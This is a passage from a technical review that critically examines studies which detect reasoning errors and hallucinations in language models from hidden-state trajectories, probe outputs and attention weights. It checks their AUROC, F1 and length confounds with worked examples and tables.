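where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. D_t is zero if nothing changed and 0.69 if the two lists have no token in common. With λ set to 1, an answer's score is the highest I_t it reaches.

This score was tested on the full GSM8K test set and on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher peak than a randomly chosen right one.

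| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K, first 50 tokens | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The score works better than chance for every model, without any training. Longer answers have more chances to reach a high peak, so Chen and colleagues also report results for the first 50 tokens. Those results are lower, so length may account for part of the full score, although later tokens could also carry real information.

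The word "instability" suggests that the change from one token to the next matters, but their own ablations indicate that it hardly does. These use 300 GSM8K problems and Llama 3.2 1B:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest entropy plus divergence | 0.657 |
| The same, with the distributions in random order | 0.652 |
| Highest entropy | 0.650 |
| Largest change in entropy | 0.563 |
| Highest divergence | 0.511 |

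Entropy alone does about as well as the combined score, and so does the combined score after shuffling has destroyed the order of events. The model got only 37 of these problems right, so the 95% interval for the first row runs from 0.55 to 0.76 and small differences mean nothing. (It got 43% of the full test set right, so the 128-token limit probably cut many of the 300 answers short.)

Chen and colleagues suggest that divergence fails because successive lists of 50 tokens overlap too little. Ordinary grammar would cause this. After "the", the likely tokens are nouns and adjectives, and after "the price" they are words like "of" and "is". The distribution changes almost completely many times in any answer, right or wrong, so the highest divergence in an answer is nearly always close to the maximum possible value.

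They also prove that a large move of the last-layer hidden state must show up as divergence:

D_t ≥ (κ²σ²/8) ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖²

Here σ measures how strongly the output scores respond to the hidden state, and κ measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the scores. The bound is weak because κ can't exceed 1 divided by the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For Llama's 128,000 tokens, even a step that moved every score by 3 units would guarantee a divergence of only about 0.00001. The bound therefore doesn't rule out large hidden-state steps that have no visible effect on the output, which could be detected only by looking at the hidden states. Chen and colleagues use the result only as intuition.

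### Early and late peaks

Chen and colleagues' most interesting finding is that answers whose I_t peaks late are less often right. They located the highest I_t in each of 100 answers by Llama 3.2 1B, this time using the full vocabulary. To test whether late peaks go with wrong answers only because the answer is nearly over, they repeated the analysis on the first 50 tokens. The counts of right answers are calculated from their percentages.

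| Position of the peak | Right answers, whole answer | Right answers, first 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 26 of 57 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Second quarter | 10 of 29 (35%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Second half | 2 of 14 (14%) | 15 of 53 (28%) |

They call early peaks "corrective" and late ones "destructive", on the theory that a model needs time to recover after an abrupt change. The trend is the same in both columns, but the late group in the first column has only 14 answers.

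A simpler explanation involves no recovery. A solution can begin in many ways, so high entropy in the first few words is harmless. Later, the model should be writing numbers that the earlier steps have already fixed, and high entropy there may mean that it hasn't computed the number. Chen and colleagues don't check whether answers with early peaks contained a mistake that the model then corrected. They describe the peak's position as "descriptive rather than causal" and claim neither a mechanism nor a way to control the model.

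On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, the score predicts in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers that are wrong but stable. But the model got only 8 of 300 questions right, far below chance, and they acknowledge that scoring only the first line of the output left very few correct answers. The result probably reflects the answer format more than reasoning.

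### Reasoning energy and the output baselines

A direct comparison between hidden states and several output measures comes from Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*. Their measure, "reasoning energy", follows each written step through the layers:

1. At each layer, compute the dot product between the hidden states of every pair of tokens in the step. This gives a table that shows which tokens the model represents as similar.
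2. Centre the table, so that only differences between tokens count.
3. Compare the tables of adjacent layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other and lower when the pattern has changed.
4. Add up 1 − CKA over all pairs of adjacent layers.

A step has high energy if the relations between its tokens keep changing from layer to layer. Wei and colleagues interpret this as computational effort. They find lower energy in wrong answers at certain points, especially in final steps, but note that this is only a correlation.

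A logistic regression predicts errors from summary statistics of the energy (such as its mean, spread and peaks), the kinds of steps in the answer, and the token count. The five baselines are the token count alone, the average log-probability of the tokens, the average entropy, the perplexity (a rescaled version of log-probability) and "self-certainty", which measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. The tests cover six question sets and three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-mini).

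Wei and colleagues report that energy matches or beats the baselines in most settings. Their main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that get flagged). A rule that flags every answer has perfect recall, so it can get a high F1 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a share p of the answers is wrong, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The table compares this score with the energy method's F1, using the success rates in their appendix.

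| Question set | Llama: energy | Llama: flag all | Gemma: energy | Gemma: flag all | Phi: energy | Phi: flag all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| MATH | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CSQA | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| StrategyQA | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
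| MuSiQue | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The energy method beats the rule by more than 0.02 in only one of 18 cases, Gemma on MATH. Scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue are high mostly because the models fail on more than 80% of the questions.

#### The zeros on StrategyQA

On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the four probability-based baselines have an F1 of exactly 0 for all three models. Wei and colleagues write that this is "not an implementation error". They argue that the probabilities are similar for right and wrong answers to true-or-false questions, so the method for choosing a threshold flags nothing.

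This explanation doesn't fit the experimental setup. The method picks the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set, where flagging nothing would score zero and flagging everything would score between 0.47 and 0.58. The baselines also average over the whole chain of thought, so a one-word answer at the end should make little difference.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold, is also 0.000 for all four baselines. A random ranking would get about 0.30 to 0.41, the share of wrong answers. Even the worst possible ranking would get about 0.17 when 30% of the answers are wrong. The zeros therefore look like missing values or a software error, and they shouldn't count as evidence that hidden states outperform the baselines.

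The other question sets may have a second problem. On all five, Llama's four probability baselines have a precision-recall area below chance. A useless score would land near chance, sometimes above and sometimes below, so consistently low values suggest that the scores contain information but rank the answers backwards, flagging confident answers as errors. Wei and colleagues define these scores so that higher values mean more confidence, which would cause this backwards ranking if they didn't reverse the scores before predicting errors.

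The energy method has a larger area under the precision-recall curve than token count in 14 of 18 cases, with the largest gap for Phi on GSM8K (0.64 against 0.40). Since the energy method includes the token count, this suggests that its other features add information. But the energy method trains a classifier on its features, while each baseline applies a threshold to a single number. A fair test would compute the same statistics from the entropy of each step, add the token count, and train the same classifier on them.

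### A probe's reading over the course of an answer

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) also study movement over time, but they track a probe's output instead of the hidden states themselves. They trained the probe on labelled examples to recognise either harmful content or mathematical errors. It combines hidden states from every second layer in the upper part of the model and has 46 to 86 million parameters, far more than the linear probes described earlier.

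After each token, the probe gives a probability that the answer will be harmful or wrong. These probabilities form a curve over the prompt and the written reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarise the curve with features such as its average, trend, peaks and volatility, and train a second classifier on them to predict the final outcome.

The ten most important features of the curve for detecting harmful content do not overlap with the ten most important for detecting mathematical errors. The most useful features for harmful content describe where the curve ends up, such as its last reading and the ratio of that reading to the highest one, while those for mathematical errors describe volatility, such as how often the curve crosses its own average.

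Chrabąszcz and colleagues say that volatility captures "the erratic nature of incorrect reasoning". Their evidence is a ranking of features by absolute SHAP value, which estimates how much a feature shifts the classifier's prediction, regardless of direction. The ranking shows that volatility affects the prediction, but not that wrong answers are more volatile.

#### How this differs from a PCA plot

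PCA chooses its axes by variance, without using labels, so movement in a PCA plot could reflect topic, position or wording. A rise in the probe's curve has a clear meaning, a higher predicted chance of error, because the probe was trained on labels for that one property.

However, the probe's output can be more or less volatile than the hidden states themselves. The states can change a lot in directions the probe doesn't measure without affecting its output, and a small change across the probe's decision boundary can make the output jump. Volatile output may also just reflect uncertainty in the probe.

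The way the probe combines tokens also affects how much its readings change. The probe converts each hidden state into a shorter list of numbers and keeps the highest value of each number so far. Without this running maximum, the readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a running maximum tends to change less often as an answer goes on. If the values came in random order, the chance that token t sets a new maximum would be 1/t, so most of the changes would come early. Longer answers would then have lower volatility per token, even if their reasoning were no steadier.

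#### How well the curve predicts errors

The probe is much better at detecting harm than mathematical errors. Its AUROC for harmful content is 0.82 to 0.97 on the dataset it was trained for, when trained on labelled conversations placed in a fixed template. Its AUROC for mathematical errors is 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. These scores are based on one reading for the whole trace, without the features of the curve.

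Features of the curve help most where this single reading is weak. In the harm experiments, they raised the AUROC by 0.22 on average in the 34 cases where the single reading's AUROC was below 0.70. On GSM8K, the gain correlates at −0.93 with the single reading's AUROC. That correlation is partly arithmetic, because the gain is the new AUROC minus the old one. If the classifier with curve features reached 0.80 for every model, the correlation would be exactly −1. Where the single reading does worse than chance, as with the AUROC of 0.31, reversing it would already give 0.69.

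The features also transfer to new types of problem within MATH, where they improved on the single reading in 38 of 49 tests, by 0.06 on average. They transfer less well between datasets, and training on GSM8K and testing on MATH, or the reverse, brought no gain for the Qwen and Llama models.

For mathematics, the classifier is almost as accurate with the first 5% of the reasoning as with all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as a sign that instability begins almost immediately, but it could equally mean that the classifier recognises hard questions, as Bulut's early probe did. Cutting at a percentage also leaves some information about length, since 5% of a long answer is more tokens than 5% of a short one. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead cut the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, accuracy was still rising at 4,000 tokens.

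#### Comparison with reading the text

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also used other language models to predict from the chain of thought whether the final response would be harmful. The best of these models reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the model being judged. Probes trained on the judged model's own labelled responses reached 0.93 to 0.97.

This is good evidence that hidden states can be more useful than the text, though the judges were at a disadvantage. They saw only the chain of thought, while the probe also used the prompt. The probe could also learn from its training data the standards of WildGuard, the automatic classifier that labeled the test data. The probe's advantage shrinks in the cases where it would matter most, when the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful, or the reverse. In those cases, it caught only about 40% of the harmful responses at a false-alarm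 rate of 5%.

When Qwen3-8B judged whether four models' mathematics solutions were correct, its balanced accuracy was 52% to 58%, little better than chance. It is easy to outperform a judge this weak, however, and the simple text features that Subhnil and colleagues used predicted correctness much better than chance.

### Extra thinking at chosen moments

A signal that predicts failure only moderately well could still be useful if it helps determine when a model should use more computation. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CLUE, tested this in *Geometry of Divergence* on τ-Bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The model talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes bookings or orders.

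They record one hidden state per turn, at the end of the customer's message or other input, and compute two measures. "Temporal curvature" is the cosine of the angle between the latest change in hidden state and the one before it, so a low value means a sharp change of direction. The variance slope measures how fast the hidden states spread out over the conversation. In all six combinations of model and task, failed conversations had lower average cosines, by 0.03 to 0.15, and lower variance slopes than successful ones.

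Most of the cosines are negative, which Liang and colleagues interpret as the model reversing direction. A null model would also give negative values. In the walk with a pull towards a centre from the section on PCA, the position shrinks by a fraction α before each random step. In many dimensions, the expected cosine between successive moves is then about −α/2. It is 0 for a pure random walk (α = 0) and −0.5 for states scattered independently around a centre (α = 1), because a move away from the centre is usually followed by a move back.

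Failed conversations also tend to be longer, and Liang and colleagues say that measuring once per turn removes the effect of length. That works if they compare conversations at the same turn. But if the states spread out quickly at first and then level off, a slope fitted to a longer conversation will be lower just because the conversation is longer.

#### The gain on τ-Bench

The intervention used two Qwen3 models that can switch a thinking mode on and off. One trigger switches it on when the cosine falls below a threshold, and the other does so when the variance slope rises above a threshold. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and its last column is the average of the other four.

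| When the model thinks | Retail, 14B | Airline, 14B | Retail, 32B | Airline, 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.6 | 19.6 | 34.7 | 13.6 | 24.1 |
| First two turns only | 36.1 | 34.8 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 34.9 |
| Always | 30.7 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 35.3 |
| High variance slope | 39.3 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 | 38.1 |
| Low cosine | 39.7 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Trained classifier | 39.8 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 39.7 |

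Liang and colleagues report a rise from 24.1% to 39.6%, with 11.2% fewer tokens. The 39.6% comes from averaging the better trigger's result in each setting, which is the variance slope for the 14B model on Airline and the cosine in the other three. Neither trigger alone averages 39.6%.

Most of the rise comes from making the model think on the first two turns, which both triggers do regardless of geometry. Doing only that raises the average to 34.9%, and the cosine trigger adds another 4.5 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because Liang and colleagues tried several thresholds on the same benchmark and report the best one for each setting. For the 14B model on Retail, success ranged from 36.3% to 39.7% across three thresholds. On Airline, the same model succeeded 38.4% of the time with the cosine trigger and 34.8% with thinking on the first two turns only. The Airline results are all multiples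 of 0.4%, which fits 250 conversations per result, so that difference would be nine conversations.

Liang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a trigger that fires equally often but at random turns, so we can't tell whether choosing turns by geometry works better than choosing them at random. Their closest substitute is a trigger that ignores geometry and fires when a classifier predicts that the model's next action will be a lookup. With the 14B model on Retail, it reached 39.3%, almost the same as the cosine trigger's 39.7%. On Airline, the best trigger of this kind reached 37.2%, compared with 38.4%.

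The variance trigger also conflicts with Liang and colleagues' own finding. It makes the model think when the variance slope is high, but they found high slopes in successful conversations. If the trigger improves results, it probably doesn't do so by detecting conversations that are about to fail.

### Usefulness and cause

A hypothetical example shows why the random control matters. Suppose a model completes 300 of 1,000 tasks, and extra thinking at any one turn lets it complete a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise fail. A trigger that fires at a random turn would then raise the total to 370. If a geometric trigger raises it to 400, only 30 of the 100 additional completions are evidence that the geometry found good moments to think. Without the random trigger for comparison, all 100 would seem to be evidence of this.

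Even those 30 wouldn't show that the geometry caused the failures. An unusual customer request could make the hidden state turn sharply and also make a mistake more likely. Thinking longer would then help because the request is hard, and the turn would be a side effect. Switching on the thinking mode also changes the text the model writes and every hidden state that follows, so a better result doesn't show that the turn caused the failures.

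Testing whether the measured property causes errors requires a more direct experiment. A researcher would alter the property in the hidden states without adding any text, for example by straightening a sharp turn in their trajectory. If the property causes errors, the error rate should fall more than it does after changes of the same size in other directions. Adding a sharp turn to the trajectory of successful reasoning should also produce errors.

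No study discussed so far has met these conditions. Sun and colleagues did not compare their steering target with any other, and when Gjølbye and colleagues pushed along the difficulty direction, the geometry they measured did not change systematically.

For someone who only wants a better customer-service agent, a trigger that reliably picks good moments to intervene is useful whether or not it measures a cause. Whether it does matters more when the model or task changes, because a side effect in one setting may be absent in the next.

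### Subject matter, scale and the models tested

The geometry of hidden states also changes with the subject and the model. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B on more than 25,000 chains of thought about law, science, code and mathematics. The main measure is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance across all problems in a subject.

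For law, this number fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one. For science it barely changed (237 and 235), for mathematics it was 501 in both models, and for code it fell by about 20%. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises legal reasoning, which "crystallises", but leaves scientific and mathematical reasoning unchanged.

These numbers don't describe reasoning directly, because Anderson computes them from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They measure how much the model's hidden states vary across prompts. Three of the eight combinations have exactly 501 components, which is odd. If 501 was the most the calculation could return, the result for mathematics doesn't show that nothing changed. The subjects are also hard to compare, because 164 coding problems can need at most 163 components, while there were 7,473 maths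 problems.

Anderson also reports a "universal oscillatory signature", an average cosine of about −0.4 between successive token-to-token moves in every subject and both models, and suggests that attention and MLP layers pull in opposite directions. The null model above gives the same value when α is 0.8, which means that successive last-layer states have a correlation of 0.2. An oscillation of this size can therefore arise without opposition between layers, as long as each state depends mostly on the word the model is about to write.

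For law, the average cosine between each answer's net change and the typical net change rose from 0.72 to 0.94 between the two Llama models, but for mathematics it hardly changed. A threshold set on one model or subject may therefore not suit another. The two models also belong to different releases, so size may not explain all of the difference.

| Study | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 8 billion |
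| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Phi-4-mini | 3 to 4 billion |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Qwen3, Gemma 4 | 4 to 32 billion |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | 8 to 32 billion |
| Anderson | Llama 3 and 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion |

The studies in earlier sections cover a similar range, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B, and most of their models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Gemma 4 is the table's only model family from 2026. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another recent model, only as a judge that reads text.

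Model size alone has no consistent effect on these signals. In Chen and colleagues' GSM8K results, AUROC rises slightly with size among the Llama models but is lower for the larger Qwen models than for the smallest. Model family matters more in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' results. The two Gemma 4 models had the weakest single readings on GSM8K and were the only ones for which features of the curve, learned on another dataset, brought a clear gain on GSM8K. Results from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 may therefore be a poor guide to newer models.

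## How attention-based methods differ

A hidden state contains what a model has computed at a token, but it doesn't show which earlier text the result came from. Attention weights record this at least in part, and researchers have also used them to detect errors. If a solution goes wrong because the model ignored a number in the question, the weights might show that directly.

### One attention head

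Each layer's attention component consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the hidden state of every token by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and the results determine how much of each token's value it copies. For token t, with keys of d numbers:

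a_{t,i} = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

o_t = Σ_i a_{t,i} v_i

The first formula is the softmax, which turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. The second gives the head's output, a weighted sum of the values. Suppose the third token of a text has the query (2, 0, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2:

| Token | Key | q · k | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
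|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| 3 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (2, 2) | (0.18, 0.18) |

The output is (0.85, 1.16). The first token has most of the weight, but the second contributes more because its value vector is four times as long.

The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. So the attention weights show which earlier positions each head reads from, while the hidden state holds the accumulated result of all heads and MLPs up to that layer. Attention also produces many weights. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a 500-token text produces 1,024 attention maps (tables of weights for all pairs of tokens) with about 128 million weights.

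Two runs can share attention weights and still differ in hidden state. If the second token's value were (0, 8), the weights would stay the same but the output would be (0.85, 2.14). Two runs can also have different weights and the same output, but only at a single token or layer. For example, if all three tokens had the same value, every set of weights would give the same output. The heads compute their weights from hidden states, so two runs with identical hidden states at every token and layer also have identical weights.

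### The dispute over attention as explanation

The disagreement over what attention weights explain predates today's large language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that consisted of a recurrent network with one attention layer. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changes the output. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. This can easily happen when the value vectors are similar.

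Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one input at a time without changing the rest of the network, which doesn't show that any trained model would have such weights. When they trained whole models to reach the same predictions with different attention, the weights generally couldn't differ as much from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. The original weights also helped a simpler network that processed each word separately, so they carried information. On some datasets, though, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could hardly explain anything there.

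Transformers' many layers add another problem. By the upper layers, the hidden state at token 2 already contains information from token 1, so attention to position 2 isn't just attention to the second word. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to account for this. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, gives half of the total weight to the token's own previous state (to represent the residual stream), and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Suppose token 2 puts a weight of 0.8 on token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 puts 0.8 on token 2 in the second. Rollout halves each weight to 0.4, so this route gives token 1 a share of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in token 3. Rollout agreed better than raw weights with tests that remove words, but it ignores the value vectors and the MLPs.

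Later work has settled part of the dispute. An attention weight alone doesn't measure influence, because the value vector also matters. Testing influence requires blocking the attention and seeing what changes. A classifier can predict errors from attention weights even if the weights don't explain those errors.

### Lookback Lens

The best-known early detector is from 2024. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, looked for answers that contradict or go beyond a document supplied in the prompt. They suspected that the model attends too little to the document in these cases and too much to its own text. For each head, they compute

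lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

where A(context) is the average weight on a token of the prompt and A(new) is the average weight on a token the model has already generated. They average the 1,024 ratios over a passage and train a logistic regression on them.

Llama 2 7B Chat wrote 1,000 news summaries and answered 2,655 questions about supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the false passages. Chuang and colleagues trained a second classifier on layer 28 hidden states from the same summaries and answers. The table gives AUROCs for passages with known boundaries and for eight-token windows, which are more realistic.

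| Classifier and training task | Known passages, same task | Known passages, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Lookback ratios, summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

With known passages, neither attention nor hidden states are consistently better. With windows, hidden-state classifiers do much better than attention-based ones on the task they were trained for and worse on the other. This fits the earlier evidence that hidden-state classifiers learn a lot about topic and format.

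Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to guide the model as it wrote. The model proposed eight versions of the next eight tokens, and the classifier picked the one it rated most faithful. On 1,000 summaries from a different news dataset, the share that were correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing by hidden states from the same layer left the share at 48.9%, so sampling eight versions wasn't enough to produce the gain. But a classifier that only read the text, trained on about 731,000 examples, did just as well (59.0%).

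The method depends on how a particular model uses its heads. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the ratios of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, for the same false token and found a correlation of 0.04 across matching positions. This makes sense because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and swapping heads along with their matrices doesn't change the function a model computes. The LEMON detector is designed to account for this. In tests on models it hadn't been trained on, it beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points, though it also uses the probabilities of the generated tokens.

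### Attention maps as graphs

An attention map can also be treated as a graph, with tokens as the nodes and attention weights as the strengths of the links. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) use a method called LapEigvals, which computes the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix used to find bottlenecks.

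LapEigvals trains a classifier on the largest eigenvalues of the Laplacian matrix from every attention head. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the matrix has zeros on one side of its diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. The eigenvalue for token i is the average attention it receives from itself and later tokens, minus its attention to itself.

| Method, on answers by Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC on six question sets |
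|---|---|
| LLM-Check's attention score, no training | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| The same score for each head, with a trained classifier | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| LapEigvals | 0.79 to 0.89 |

Most of the improvement comes from training a classifier on separate heads, and the Laplacian adds a few points. The attention maps also cover the question, so the classifier's output could partly reflect which questions the model tends to get wrong, as a hidden-state probe's can.

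#### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In such cases, many heads put most of their weight on the first token. Researchers call a token that collects this kind of attention a sink. Its value vector is often small, so a weight of 0.9 on it may change the hidden state very little.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) argues that several attention-based detectors implicitly depend on sinks. Each LapEigvals eigenvalue is a token's sink score (the average attention it receives) minus its attention to itself. LLM-Check's attention score averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, and this self-attention falls when sinks take more of the weight. No exact formula links the lookback ratio to sink scores, but a strong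 sink leaves less weight for all the other tokens.

Binkowski and colleagues' own detector, SinkProbe, uses the highest sink scores in each attention head. The top score nearly always belongs to a prompt token, usually the first. The next-highest scores belong to answer tokens more often, especially on GSM8K. Among the middle layers, the probe relied most on those where the size of the attention output differed between true and false answers. The researchers point out that this association doesn't show causation.

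#### Length and position

SinkProbe's features are meant to be independent of text length, but a simple null model shows that they can depend on it. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. The first token gets a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third and so on. Its sink score is 0.052 in a 100-token text and 0.016 in a 400-token text. A classifier could therefore infer text length from the top score, even though the head behaves the same way in both texts.

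A sink can have a similar effect on the lookback ratio. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the first token always gets 0.6 of the weight, and the remaining 0.4 is spread evenly over all tokens, including the first. After 10 generated tokens the ratio is 0.73, and after 400 it is 0.89. The ratio rises only because the 0.6 on the first token stays fixed while the other weights shrink, but the rise makes the answer seem increasingly faithful to the prompt.

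Attention-based detectors need the same controls for length and position as detectors based on hidden-state paths. They also need a test that either excludes the first token or adds its attention weight as a separate feature.

### A spectral signature of valid proofs

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, makes the strongest claim for attention graphs, that valid mathematical reasoning has its own spectral signature. The method combines attention weights with hidden states:

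1. Average the attention maps of a layer's heads, and make every link work in both directions.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. Those with small eigenvalues vary slowly between strongly linked tokens, and those with large eigenvalues vary sharply.
3. Write the hidden states of all tokens as a combination of these eigenvectors.
4. Measure the share of their squared length that falls on the sharply varying half. This is the high-frequency energy ratio, or HFER.

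A low HFER means that tokens with strong attention links tend to have similar hidden states. Noël ran seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 454 proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. HFER was lower for valid proofs. When Noël chose the measure, layer and threshold on separate data, classification accuracy was 83% to 86%, compared with about 57% for always answering "invalid".

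#### Who wrote the proofs, and who labelled them

The original set contains 154 valid proofs written by people and 300 invalid ones written by language models, so a method that only detects who wrote a proof would score very high. Noël tested for this by making 40 corrupted variants of the human proofs, with steps deleted or wrong lemmas swapped in. For Llama 3.2 1B, HFER in the last layer rose from 0.33 to 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the invalid proofs in the main data. This is good evidence that HFER responds to more than authorship, but the rise is only about two fifths of the original gap, and authorship may account for much of the rest.

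The labels are a bigger problem. When the method classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël looked at the proof again and often concluded that Lean had failed for technical reasons, such as a timeout. This changed 33 to 51 labels per model. As a result, 187 of the 454 proofs are labelled valid in the test of Qwen2.5 7B and 205 in the test of Llama 3.2 1B, although a proof's validity doesn't depend on which model processes it. In an audit of 51 of the relabelled proofs, 14% were incomplete and contained an admission of failure.

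For Llama 3.1 8B, Noël reports 94.1% accuracy with a tuned threshold, after changing 39 labels (8.6% of the total) that differed from the method's predictions. Changing such labels automatically raises the method's accuracy. With the original labels and the same threshold, accuracy would be about 85.5%.

Another of Noël's measures, smoothness, has to lie between 0 and 1 according to its formula. The reported averages range from −0.14 to 1.01, so the code must be computing something else.

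#### Ordinary mathematical text

The signature is much weaker outside Lean. On 227 solutions to MATH problems in ordinary language, a threshold reached 77.1% accuracy, while always choosing the more common outcome gives 76.6%. On a balanced set of 106, it reached 68.4%, so there seems to be some signal.

A more encouraging result comes from using HFER to choose among 16 attempts to prove the same theorem, where differences in difficulty between theorems can't affect the choice. The chosen attempt was a successful proof 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% when choosing by the model's own log-probability and 22.4% when choosing at random. Combining HFER with log-probability raised the success rate to 37.1%.

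### Sentences that later reasoning depends on

One clear advantage of attention for studying a chain of thought is that it links each sentence to earlier ones. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses these links to find the sentences that matter most. It identifies both the sentences that all later ones attend to heavily and the "receiver heads" that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences.

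Two further tests check whether these sentences influence the text that follows. The first compares the model's final answers, over 100 continuations, when it writes the sentence and when it writes one with a different meaning instead. The second suppresses attention to the sentence and measures how the tokens of each later sentence change. All three methods tend to select sentences in which the model makes a plan or goes back to reconsider.

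Identifying important sentences doesn't by itself detect errors, since an important sentence can be right or wrong, but it could help trace them. If a wrong answer depends on a mistaken plan in the third sentence, blocking attention to that sentence should change the steps that follow from it.

### Hidden states and attention compared

| | Hidden-state paths | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The accumulated result of all heads and MLPs at each token | Which earlier tokens each head reads from, and with what weight |
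| What an error might look like | An unusual position, step or turn | Too little weight on relevant text, or too much on a few tokens |
| Tracing the source | Shows when the state changed, but not which earlier text caused it | Suggests earlier tokens or sentences that researchers can then test |
| Main confounds | Length, position, difficulty, topic and wording | The same ones, plus attention sinks and the number of tokens that share the weight |
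| Evidence from intervention | Small gains from steering, without comparisons to other targets | Blocking attention changes later sentences, but this hasn't been tied to errors |

Some errors should be easier to see in attention than others. In the earlier example of the £80 jacket, if the model attended to both percentages but combined them wrongly, the lookback ratio would look normal. If it forgot the tax, a low weight on "20% tax" would be a more natural warning sign. Hidden states could in principle reflect both mistakes, since they also include what the MLPs add. In the plots by Ning and colleagues, the MLP outputs lie apart from the attention outputs.

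Detectors can also pick up differences in what the model is doing rather than in how well it reasons. In the airline tasks that Liang and colleagues used to study hidden-state paths, 39% of three-action sequences in failed conversations included a database change, compared with 15% in successful ones. An agent that changes bookings will attend to different text from one that only looks them up, so the same imbalance could affect attention-based detectors.

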